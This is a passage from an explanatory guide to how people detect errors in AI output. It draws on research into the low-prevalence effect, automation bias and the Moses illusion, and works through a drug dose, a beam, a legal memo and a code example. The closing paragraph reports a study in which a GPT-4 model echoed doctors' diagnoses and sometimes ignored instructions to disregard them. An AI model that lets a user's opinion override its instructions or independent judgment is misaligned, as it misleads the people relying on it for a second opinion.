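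For a student checking an AI, a false alarm may waste only the time a lookup takes. In the previous section, a lookup cost $2 and a wrong dose for a hospital patient cost $5,000. If 1% of the doses are wrong and a lookup always settles the question, the best c is about −1.6. With that c, she would look up more than 99% of the wrong doses and 73% of the right ones, which is close to looking up everything.

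People don't seem to adjust fully to the consequences of missing something. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned larger rewards, but when prevalence and reward conflicted, prevalence affected performance more. Students who are told that a missed error could kill someone may therefore still be less suspicious than the stakes warrant.

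### What changes when targets become rare

Kosovicheva and colleagues found that their drivers' sensitivity was 2.31 at 50% prevalence and 2.53 at 4%, not a significant difference, while c rose from 0.24 to 0.99. If both mistakes had been equally serious, the best c at 4% prevalence would have been about 1.26. By that standard, the drivers moved in the right direction but not quite far enough, although missing a pedestrian is worse than braking for nothing.

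*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one. This threshold, called the criterion, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Rarity did not reliably change sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true effect is probably smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

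*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. At d′ = 2 and 1% prevalence, someone who did this would catch about 32% of errors. The best rate would be 10% if misses and false alarms were equally bad, but 84% if a miss were 99 times as bad. In the study, people found more rare targets when they were falsely told that they had missed some.

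Accurate feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people who were told after every item whether they had been right shifted their criterion more than people who got no feedback. In the road experiments, the effect nearly vanished without such feedback. Drivers missed 26.6% of hazards when hazards were rare and 23.6% when they were common. Feedback probably has this effect because people who are repeatedly told that "no" was correct learn how rare the targets are.

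In the experiment described in the previous section, programmers caught more silent defects after seeing their results. However, four of the six tasks contained faulty code, so the programmers learned from their results that mistakes were common. A student who gets feedback on a tool that is right 99% of the time learns that mistakes are rare, and may become less willing to call an answer wrong.

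Teaching can change students' sensitivity, their criterion or both, and a higher catch rate alone does not show which has changed. Suppose a class catches 60% of errors before a course and wrongly rejects 10% of right answers. If it catches 80% of errors afterwards but wrongly rejects 24% of right answers, its sensitivity is still about 1.5 and the students have only become more suspicious. If it catches 80% and still rejects only 10% of right answers, its sensitivity has risen to about 2.1. Greater suspicion may be what the class needed, especially in a field where missed errors do serious harm. Greater sensitivity is more valuable, because students can then catch more errors without rejecting more right answers, but a warning is unlikely to produce it.

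### The DiagnosUs experiment

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would find more rare targets if targets were common among the items they got feedback on. They used DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which the instructions for a related experiment described as cancerous cells.

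Participants received feedback on a third of the images, and these counted towards the prizes. They received no feedback on the other two-thirds, of which 20% showed blasts for every participant. Among the images with feedback, 20% showed blasts for some participants and 50% did for others. Within each of these groups, some participants answered yes or no to whether an image showed a blast, and others gave the probability that it did.

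When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, participants missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together. This looks mainly like a change of criterion. The more balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all images from 20% to 30%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

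Giving probabilities did not clearly help individuals, but it helped when the researchers combined nine people's judgements. In the group whose feedback contained 20% blasts, votes missed 28% of blasts, and averaged probabilities missed far fewer.

Epping and colleagues then used the feedback images to correct for people's tendency to give probabilities that were too high or too low. Correcting each person separately raised individual misses to nearly 60%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. The researchers attribute the extra misses to the small number of feedback images per person. The formula for the best criterion suggests another reason. When only one cell in five is a blast, a doubtful cell is probably healthy, so an accurate estimate of the probability that it is a blast will often be below the 50% needed to count as a "yes". Correcting the combined judgements as well reduced misses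 to about 9%, with false alarms still at about 3%.

#### When several people check

Adding checkers doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues also analysed an older experiment in which Vanderbilt University undergraduates classified the same kind of images. The students knew the proportion of blasts before each block of images and got no feedback during the main task. At 10% prevalence they missed 51% of the blasts, so knowing that targets are rare may be enough to produce the effect. Taking a majority vote among seven students led to even more misses, because most of the voters were usually wrong about a blast.

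How a class combines students' judgements affects how many errors it misses. If three students each miss 51% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 52%, but rechecking anything that even one student doubts misses only about 13%. The gain would be smaller with real students, whose misses overlap because the same rarity affects all of them. Rechecking every doubted item would also give the class more false alarms to look up.

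### What this suggests for practice material

Students who practise only on ordinary output from an accurate tool may be learning to say "looks fine". *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment on DiagnosUs with pictures of skin lesions, found that after a block in which targets were rare and feedback was given, people needed more evidence to report a target in the next block. The results suggest including many more errors in practice than students will meet in real use, perhaps in half of the answers, and promptly telling students which errors they missed.

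According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways in 2007 to reduce the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The only one that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback, but false alarms also rose. Teachers should therefore count false alarms as well as missed errors. Training should include correct answers too, because students who see only errors cannot learn when to accept an answer.

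In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays that contained a T and gave feedback improved detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. Further tests suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

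In their next experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra targets were Ts, people found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment explained this by showing that people looked first at items that resembled the target they had practised on, but did not examine more of the display. If checking text works the same way, a student who practises only on invented citations may get better at spotting those but not at spotting a real case that decided the opposite of what the tool claims. Practice errors should therefore cover the kinds that matter in the subject, including those that the tool rarely makes.

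None of this shows how long the benefit would last. The DiagnosUs participants were still getting feedback while they labelled the other images, and a student who leaves the course for an accurate tool will begin to learn again that errors are rare. Knowledge that raises her sensitivity might last longer than practice that only lowers her criterion, which could wear off within weeks.

### How far this applies to AI answers

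*EduPanel (2026)* had experts review an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in about a quarter of the ratings. The study did not vary how common errors were. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so they often missed even large errors.

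These rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. If only 1% of the AI's ratings were wrong and misses and false alarms were equally serious, a reviewer with that sensitivity would do best to accept almost every rating. If a miss were 99 times as serious as a false alarm, a reviewer using the best criterion would catch about 71% of the errors and reject about 29% of the correct ratings. Reviewers like these would not be much use against rare errors unless false alarms did little harm.

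In Patterson and Kunar's *The message matters* (2024), students looked for cancer in mammograms, 10% of which showed it, while a computer gave advice that was right for two-thirds of the images. They missed more cancers and raised more false alarms when the advice was wrong. They missed fewer cancers when the computer gave only definite warnings than when it labelled every image. But although the cancers were rare, wrong advice was common, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the advice is almost always right.

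There are reasons to expect some effect with text. *You shall not pass* found a similar shift when people compared faces to detect rare fake IDs. Both that task and labelling a blood cell involve judging one item rather than searching a cluttered picture, and deciding whether a dose or a line of code looks right is similar. However, a reader can often settle the question by looking something up, which the people in these experiments could not do.

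The effect is therefore most likely to matter when a student decides whether an answer looks odd enough to check. If she looks up every child's dose as a rule, her criterion for oddness no longer determines which ones she checks.

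## The subject knowledge needed to recognise an error

A pharmacy student can look up any answer that seems odd to her, but whether it seems odd depends on what she already knows. A beginner can catch some errors with a search engine, but catching others requires knowing a specific fact, such as which drugs leave the body through the kidneys. Even people who know the fact often fail to use it.

### Five kinds of error

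The table sorts errors by what a reader has to know in order to find them.

| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented or misattributed source | A brief cites a real ruling for the opposite of what the court decided | Where to find the ruling, and how to read it |
| Wrong value | A load calculation gives newtons where it should give kilonewtons | Roughly how large the answer should be |
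| Correct rule applied outside its conditions | A plan gives the standard dose to a patient with failing kidneys | What the rule assumes, and which facts of the case break the assumption |
| Omitted exception or risk | A plan adds an anticoagulant and ignores the patient's daily ibuprofen | What a complete answer would contain |
| Conclusion its evidence does not support | A summary recommends a drug for newborns because it worked in adults | How people in the field argue from evidence |

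An invented source is the easiest of these errors for a beginner to expose, because a search for it finds nothing. A real source cited for something it doesn't contain takes more skill to detect. To catch the error in how the CorMedix opinion cited a 2007 decision, for example, a reader has to open the decision and understand what the court decided.

A wrong value stands out to someone who has a rough idea of the right one. A nurse who has given a drug many times will probably notice a tenfold overdose, but is much less likely to notice a dose that is 20% too high. Catching an error of that size requires looking up the correct dose.

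A correct rule applied outside its conditions is harder to catch, because every sentence in the answer can be true. Binary search, a fast way of finding an item in a list, works only if the list is in order. If an AI uses it on an unsorted list, the search code itself is correct, and a student who compares it with her textbook will find that it matches and become more confident in a program that doesn't work. She will ask whether the rule applies only if she knows that it has conditions.

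An omission is hard to catch because there is no incorrect sentence to notice. The US label for enoxaparin, an injected drug that prevents and treats blood clots, advises doctors to stop other drugs that increase bleeding before starting it, or to monitor the patient closely if they don't (manufacturer's copy, Apotex, 2019). If a treatment plan leaves out the patient's daily ibuprofen, only a reader who already knows to check for such drugs will notice.

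A conclusion that goes beyond its evidence can come with accurate citations and numbers. To reject it, a reader has to know, for example, that a trial in adults is weak evidence about newborns, or that a court's passing remark doesn't bind other courts.

These categories overlap. Giving a standard dose to a patient with failing kidneys applies a rule outside its conditions and also omits an exception. A teacher can still use the categories to see what a course leaves out. Lessons about invented citations, for instance, do little to prepare students for errors they can recognise only with subject knowledge.

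### Which errors students notice

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to describe AI mistakes they had met and how they had recognised them. Wrong or non-existent sources came up most, in nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about particular problems, followed by other made-up information. The researchers sorted these comments into seven groups, none of which was for rules applied to cases they don't cover or for unsupported conclusions. Such errors may still be common, because students could report only the errors they had noticed.

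Just over half of the comments about recognising mistakes described an impression rather than checking. Most often, the answer had seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. One student mentioned answers far from what they expected "even though you don't know how to solve it". Such an expectation comes from knowing the subject, and it can work well. But some students judged by style, suspecting answers that were too long, too general or full of big words. They would miss an error in a short, specific and plainly written answer.

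Students may absorb errors in explanations of things they are still learning. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied the feedback that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave to 70 students on a mock exam in introductory statistics. Although the model had the instructors' correct answers, about 7% of its 2,389 pieces of feedback contained errors, ranging from small technical slips to misleading explanations of concepts. This count is broad, including anything that might confuse a first-term student, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

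The person who grades the real exam found these errors. Herklotz and colleagues did not set out to test whether the students noticed them, but a student who has just got a question wrong is badly placed to spot a flaw in the explanation, because it covers the concept she has misunderstood.

### A dose that is right for most patients

Suppose an 84-year-old woman weighing 50 kg has a blood clot in her leg, and an AI recommends 50 mg of enoxaparin (1 mg/kg) every 12 hours. A blood test shows 1.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove.

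The AI's plan gives a standard dose for a leg clot. CMS's *Enoxaparin*, a table of approved doses from the US agency that runs Medicare, lists 1 mg/kg every 12 hours as one of the usual treatments. A student who looks up the dose will therefore find the AI's figure and may check no further.

The same document has a second table, for patients whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Creatinine clearance is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute, and below that threshold the treatment dose is 1 mg/kg once a day. Doctors usually estimate clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

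clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

For this patient, that gives

(140 − 84) × 50 / (72 × 1.5) × 0.85 ≈ 22 mL/min

She should get 50 mg once a day, so the plan would give her twice the approved amount. The main danger is bleeding. Apotex's label has the same threshold of 30 mL/min, and under it doctors should monitor older patients for an increased risk of bleeding. The label text in NDCList's *Enoxaparin Sodium Injection* has no dose change between 30 and 50 mL/min, but doctors should observe those patients carefully.

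Small changes in the patient decide whether the AI's plan is right:

| Patient | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Clearance (mL/min) | Injections of 1 mg/kg per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, 84, 50 kg | 1.5 | 22 | One |
| Woman, 84, 50 kg | 1.2 | 28 | One |
| Woman, 84, 70 kg | 1.5 | 31 | Two |
| Man, 40, 80 kg | 1.5 | 74 | Two |

The man has the same blood creatinine level as the first woman but more than three times her clearance. Muscle produces creatinine, so an old, light person makes little of it, and their blood level can look only slightly raised even when their kidneys are working badly.

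To suspect the plan at all, a student needs to know that:

- the kidneys remove enoxaparin, so it builds up in a patient whose kidneys work poorly
- too much of it can cause serious bleeding
- kidney function declines with age, and a creatinine of 1.5 can mean severe impairment in someone old and light.

She can look up the rest, including the formula, the threshold and the reduced dose. Someone who knows none of the three facts has no reason to open the second table. If the plan doesn't mention creatinine, she also has to know to ask for it.

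Checking the plan takes further knowledge, because a careless check can confirm the wrong dose. Many hospital laboratories report kidney function with another formula, the 2021 CKD-EPI equation. It gives about 34 for this woman, partly because it scales the result to a standard body larger than hers. A student who compares 34 with the threshold of 30 will approve the plan. The student also has to know what the drug is for. After one type of heart attack (STEMI), the usual repeat dose for patients aged 75 or older is already lower, at 0.75 mg/kg, whereas for a clot in the leg, age alone does not change the dose.

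The same kind of error occurs in law. An AI may accurately state the general time limit for injury claims when the defendant is a city council, even though many places set a shorter deadline for claims against public bodies. To catch the error, a student needs to know that such exceptions exist, but can look up the exact deadline. A student who doesn't know this will check the answer against the general limit and conclude that it is correct.

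### How far expertise protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
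| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the least experienced group, but still misread over half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Part of the drop in accuracy may be because these mammograms were harder to read, since they were different images from the ones with correct suggestions. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than a student would see from a good current tool.

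The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so an accurate AI can hide a lack of expertise. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong and these rates still held, the inexperienced radiologists would rate 79% of all mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones 82%. A supervisor looking at overall results would hardly see a difference.

Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without an AI's marks. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Those 30 readings probably came from just three people, so this is weak evidence that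 experts are immune. Still, experts also did better in the mammogram results and in *Looks Fine to Me*, where advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners.

#### What medical students used

*Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 148 final-year students at Imperial College London. The students judged whether GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had correctly answered ten questions from past final exams. Five of its answers were wrong. On the median question, 61% of those who responded judged the answer correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure fell to 56% when the researchers left out students whose reasons were vague or inaccurate.

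False alarms were a large part of the problem in the results for single questions. On average, 71% of students recognised a wrong answer as wrong, but 43% rejected a right one. These rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7, lower than the 1.1 of the experts who reviewed ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel*. If a tool were wrong once in 100 answers, students like these would catch 71 of the 100 errors in 10,000 answers and reject about 4,300 correct answers. The averages are rough because the share of students responding fell from 98% on one question to 59% on another.

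Students who gave accurate reasons usually named something specific. Of those reasons, 62% included a particular pathology test, 24% a blood marker and 14% a symptom. When Waldock and colleagues asked what earlier learning the students had used, 46% of the responses named taught modules, 33% outside resources such as question banks and 21% the school's online materials. Of the comments about the most valuable official teaching, 72% named the pathology module or interactive sessions that worked through cases with questions.

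The students' answers indicate that they relied on detailed knowledge of disease when they had to decide. Only 5% were familiar with "clinical prompt engineering", the skill of writing instructions for a medical AI. These results don't show that pathology teaching makes students better at judging AI, because every student had been taught pathology and exam questions about diagnosis naturally call for it. The students also hadn't finished revising, since their finals were about eight weeks away.

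#### Knowledge also prevents false alarms

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems, each with a chatbot's recommendation. Six recommendations contained deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Students who had rated their programming knowledge higher were better at following good recommendations and rejecting bad ones (r = 0.37). This modest link accounts for about 14% of the variation between students.

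The benefit of programming knowledge seems to come mostly from accepting good recommendations. Students with more of it wrongly rejected fewer good recommendations (r = −0.44), but their knowledge did not significantly predict how many flawed ones they followed. Neither did anything else the researchers measured beforehand, including knowledge of AI. Knowledge may have protected the students more than these results suggest, because a group of 50 is too small to detect a weak link and the students rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test. Avoiding false alarms is still valuable when nearly everything the AI produces is right, because a student who wrongly doubts half of it will soon give up checking.

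Students with less knowledge may gain the most from AI while being least able to tell when it misleads them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot and rank them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who started weakest improved most, though they also had the most room to improve. No comparison group re-ranked the diagnoses without AI, so some of the changes may have come from students reconsidering their answers.

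The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy had improved and those whose accuracy had worsened both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy hadn't changed. Hayden and colleagues concluded that the students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. The ratings don't quite show this, because a student whom the AI had misled could truthfully say that it had influenced her a lot. But they do suggest that feeling helped by an AI is a poor guide to whether it was right.

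### Overlooking errors about things one knows

Ignorance is only part of the problem, so teaching more of the subject won't fully solve it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that gaps in knowledge and biases in thinking contribute to diagnostic failures to a comparable degree. People can also fail to notice when a sentence contradicts a fact they know, which psychologists call knowledge neglect.

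The best-known example is a trivia question about how many of each animal Moses took onto the ark. People usually say two, even if they know that the ark was Noah's. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) tested how much knowing the fact helps. They gave 200 people 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a false detail like this one. The instructions warned that some questions were impossible to answer, and every question included that as a response option. Afterwards, participants answered direct questions about the same facts.

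Participants fell for the false detail 52% of the time even when they knew the relevant fact. The figure was only slightly higher, at 54%, when facts they did not know were included. The prevalence effect cannot be the cause, because half of the questions contained an error.

Lack of effort explains only a little of it. In another of their experiments, some students won or lost 30 cents on each question and could earn up to €12. They fell for 40% of the false details, compared with 48% among students who had no money at stake.

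How close the false detail is to the truth matters more. Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981, found that it disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses, as Speckmann and Unkelbach recount. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) also traces the illusion to how close the wrong word is in meaning to the right one. This makes AI errors harder to notice, because language models produce words that fit the context. A wrong drug is likely to be a similar drug, and a wrong court is likely to be one that hears similar cases.

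An error's position also affects whether people notice it. When Erickson and Mattson put the wrong name at the start of a statement and asked whether it was true, people missed about 27% of the errors instead of 52%. An error in the main claim of an AI's answer may therefore be easier to notice than one in a background detail, such as a passing mention of a patient's normal kidney function.

Expertise reduces the Moses illusion but does not remove it. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own subject and were less likely to repeat those errors later. They still missed some even when the wrong words were bold and underlined, so they probably had not skipped over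 them.

Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that missing an error harmed people's later memory of the fact, even if they had known it before. They also found that people caught more errors when errors were common. This is evidence that the prevalence effect, which researchers have mostly studied with pictures, extends to written material.

The people in these experiments had to answer questions while watching for errors. A student who reviews a finished plan only has to look for errors, so she may do better. But she could miss the error in the enoxaparin plan in the same way. She might write in an exam that the kidneys remove enoxaparin and approve the plan an hour later, because nothing in "1 mg/kg twice daily" reminds her to think about kidneys.

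### Leaving an error in place

People may also defer to an AI when the right answer is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five parts of the student's answer as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct parts, so the fair grade was 8, and others saw one, so it was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

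When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

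The checklist made the fair grade easy to work out, so a lack of subject knowledge is unlikely to explain these results. Most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI. The proposed grade was three points too low, and teachers left nearly half of that gap uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had proposed the grade. Students may therefore need practice in overruling any source that sounds confident, whether it is a person or an AI.

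It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh grades. Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teachers who rated the grader as more able did correct harsh grades less. But teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and generous grades, although the difference was smaller for harsh ones. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

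The AI label had a significant effect on harsh grades among teachers who were confident with technology (about 0.5 points), were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or taught humanities. It had no significant effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers or those less confident with technology. Monash Business School describes the first three of these groups as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. In the paper, however, Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the differences between groups are uncertain. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it doesn't truly differ between them.

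The experiment suggests, but does not establish, that confidence with technology makes people defer more to AI. It does not support the idea that students who are comfortable with AI will be better at overruling it. If strictness makes an AI seem competent, students may also be slow to challenge a plan that is too cautious, such as one that withholds enoxaparin from a patient who needs it. Nobody has shown this for medical advice, and the teachers in this experiment judged only grades.

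## How to choose what to check and how to check it

A long AI answer may contain 40 claims, and a student may have time to check only five properly. She has to choose which five. Almost any answer would pass many of the checks people make, so for each claim she also has to find a check that would give a different result if the claim were wrong.

### A procedure for one answer

1. Split the output into claims that could each be wrong separately. "The 2007 ruling bars this lawsuit" contains three: that the ruling exists, that it says this, and that it applies here.
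2. Rank the claims by how much harm each would do if it were wrong, and then by how likely it is to be wrong.
3. For each claim near the top, find something to check it against that doesn't depend on the AI.
4. Spend the available time there. If a claim could do serious harm and she cannot check it, she should ask someone who can, or leave it out.
5. Write down which claims she checked, what she checked them against, and which she only trusted.

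Harm is usually easier to judge than likelihood. A law student knows that a wrong filing deadline can lose a case, but she cannot tell whether the chance of an error is 1% or 0.1%. When errors are rare, students should therefore rank what to check mainly by the harm an error would cause.

Some users already work roughly like this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of how people handle AI mistakes, one participant checked more when a wrong answer would matter more, when they didn't know enough to settle the question themselves, and when the answer seemed illogical. The first two are good reasons to check, but the third can't help anyone find silent errors, because nothing about them seems wrong.

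Exact quotations, page references and figures are more likely to be wrong than general statements, and so are rules that changed recently. It also matters whether the tool looked the answer up or produced it from memory. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a course at Lehigh University that teaches students to check every reference a general chatbot supplies, but only a 25% sample of what a tool extracts from papers it is given.

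Random sampling saves effort but often misses rare errors. If one of 20 extracted results is wrong, a random sample of five will include it only 25% of the time. If four are wrong, the sample will include at least one of them 72% of the time. Students can therefore use sampling to detect an unreliable tool, but to catch a single dangerous mistake they should check the claims that would be dangerous if wrong.

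Showing people the model's uncertainty helps a little. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw an uncertainty rating for the whole answer used the internet in 53% of cases where the model was wrong and 38% where it was right. Without a rating, the figures were 57% and 48%. The rating mostly reduced checks of right answers, and people still did not check nearly half of the wrong ones online.

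The third step matters most, because a check against something that shares the AI's mistake will confirm the mistake. The AI's summary of a textbook, unlike the textbook itself, is not independent of the AI. For software, *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) lists tests, traces of what a program does at each step, specifications, documentation and measurements as ways to settle whether code is right. Tests can settle this only if they come from the specification. If the AI misread the specification and then wrote the tests, its code will probably pass them.

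The written record is for whoever uses the work next. The line "citations not checked" at the top of the CorMedix opinion might have kept it off the public docket. The record also makes it harder for a student to convince herself that she has verified something she has only reread.

The procedure as a whole appears to be untested. Researchers have tested some of its parts, with mixed results.

### What each method can find

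| Method | What it can expose | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering first: committing to her own answer before seeing the AI's | Different conclusions, and points the AI left out | Mistakes she would make herself |
| Deriving the result by another route | Wrong formulas and slips in calculation | A wrong assumption that both routes share |
| Testing units and limits | Mixed-up units and impossible values | A wrong value of a plausible size |
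| Trying cases built to break the answer | Rules that fail outside their usual conditions | Failures she didn't think of |
| Reading the cited source | Invented, misquoted and misdescribed sources | Errors in the source, and later changes to the rule |
| Searching for what is missing | Omitted exceptions and risks | Anything also missing from the list she compares it with |

An engineering problem shows how an error can pass two of these checks and fail a third. Suppose a beam 6 m long rests on a simple support at each end and carries a load of 10 kilonewtons (kN) per metre. An engineer needs its largest bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be. The AI uses the formula wL²/12, where w is the load per metre and L is the length, and gets 30 kN·m.

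The units are right, since kN/m times m² is kN·m. The limits are right too, because the moment falls to zero if the load or the length does. The student then works out the moment from the forces. The total load is 60 kN, so each support pushes up with 30 kN. About the middle of the beam, one support contributes 30 × 3 = 90 kN·m, and the load on that half subtracts 30 × 1.5 = 45 kN·m, which leaves 45 kN·m.

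The AI's figure is a third too low because it used the formula for a beam with rigidly fixed ends. The correct formula here is wL²/8. The second route caught the error because the student started from the drawing of the beam. If she had taken the assumption of fixed ends from the AI's answer, her own calculation could have confirmed the wrong figure.

### A legal memo

Suppose shareholders have sued a company in a US federal court, claiming it misled them. The company asks whether it can get the suit dismissed before trial, and an AI drafts a memo advising it not to try. According to the memo, *Conley v. Gibson*, a Supreme Court decision from 1957, lets a court dismiss a complaint only if it is clear that the plaintiffs could prove no set of facts that would entitle them to win. The memo also gives the deadline for responding to the suit and a short history of the company.

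The student checks the deadline and the *Conley* claim first and leaves the history until last, because the client will notice any mistakes in it. The deadline is quick to check. Under the federal rules, a defendant usually has 21 days after receiving the complaint, but a US defendant that agreed to a request to skip formal delivery has 60 days from the date of the request, so she needs to look in the client's file as well as the rules. *Conley* takes longer to check, but all of the memo's advice depends on it.

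#### Does the case exist?

Finding a cited case in a court database shows that the case exists, but not much else. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check academic references, found that looking up a publication's permanent identifier (its DOI) caught 57% of the bad references in the easiest group but only 12% and 9% in the two harder groups. Court citations work differently, but looking them up has the same weakness.

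#### Does it hold what the memo claims?

She opens the decision and finds the rule almost word for word. She also checks whose words they are, because an opinion often sets out the losing side's argument at length, and an accurate quotation can come from a dissent. Here the sentence is the court's own and the court relied on it, so a student who stops here will approve the memo.

#### Is it still good law?

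To find out, she uses a citator, a database that lists later decisions citing a case and marks those that questioned or overruled it. There she finds *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court said the "no set of facts" phrase had "earned its retirement". A complaint now has to state enough facts to make the claim plausible. She has to read *Twombly* itself, because a citator's warning may concern some other part of the older case.

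The memo leaves out a statute that none of these checks would reveal. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires shareholders alleging fraud to state facts that strongly suggest the defendants had the required state of mind, such as knowing that their statements were false. The student might find this omission by comparing the memo with the headings of a practice guide to shareholder suits, or by listing, before reading the memo, what she expects it to cover. Given the newer ruling and the statute, asking for a dismissal looks much more promising than the memo suggested.

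### A program that passes its tests

Suppose a programming student asks for a function that divides a bill among several people. The specification has two requirements: the shares, in whole cents, must add up to the bill, and they must be as equal as possible. The AI writes this in Python:

```
def split(total, people):
    share = round(total / people)
    return [share] * people
```

The assignment comes with two tests, one splitting 900 cents among three people and the other splitting 1,000 cents among four. The function passes both, and running them again would not change that. Reading the code may not help either, because each line does something sensible.

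A better check, based on the specification, is to add up the shares. When three people split 1,000 cents, each pays 333, and the total is 999. When they split 2,000 cents, each pays 667, and the total is 2,001. If she writes a short loop to try every bill from 1 to 1,000 cents with 1 to 10 people, the total is wrong in 7,073 of the 10,000 cases. The fault is common in use, but both supplied tests missed it because they happened to use amounts that divide evenly.

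She reports the problem, and the AI rewrites the function so that the last person pays whatever is left over. Every total is now right. But when ten people split 1,009 cents, nine pay 100 and the last pays 109, which breaks the second requirement. Her loop could not find this because it checked only the sum, so she has to add a check that no two shares differ by more than one cent.

The specification doesn't cover some cases. The function crashes if the number of people is zero, and nobody has said what it should do with a refund. Tests can't show what the right behaviour is in these cases, so she has to ask whoever wrote the specification.

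### Rereading and asking the AI again

Rereading is a weak check, since people overlook false details even when they know the facts. Asking the same AI whether it is sure is not much better, because the model has no new information and its first answer is now part of its input.

The user's opinion can also influence the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had US doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first. Others wrote their own answers first and pasted them in with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had gone first. The doctors' answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it had instructions to disregard them. *Clinician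 input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse.

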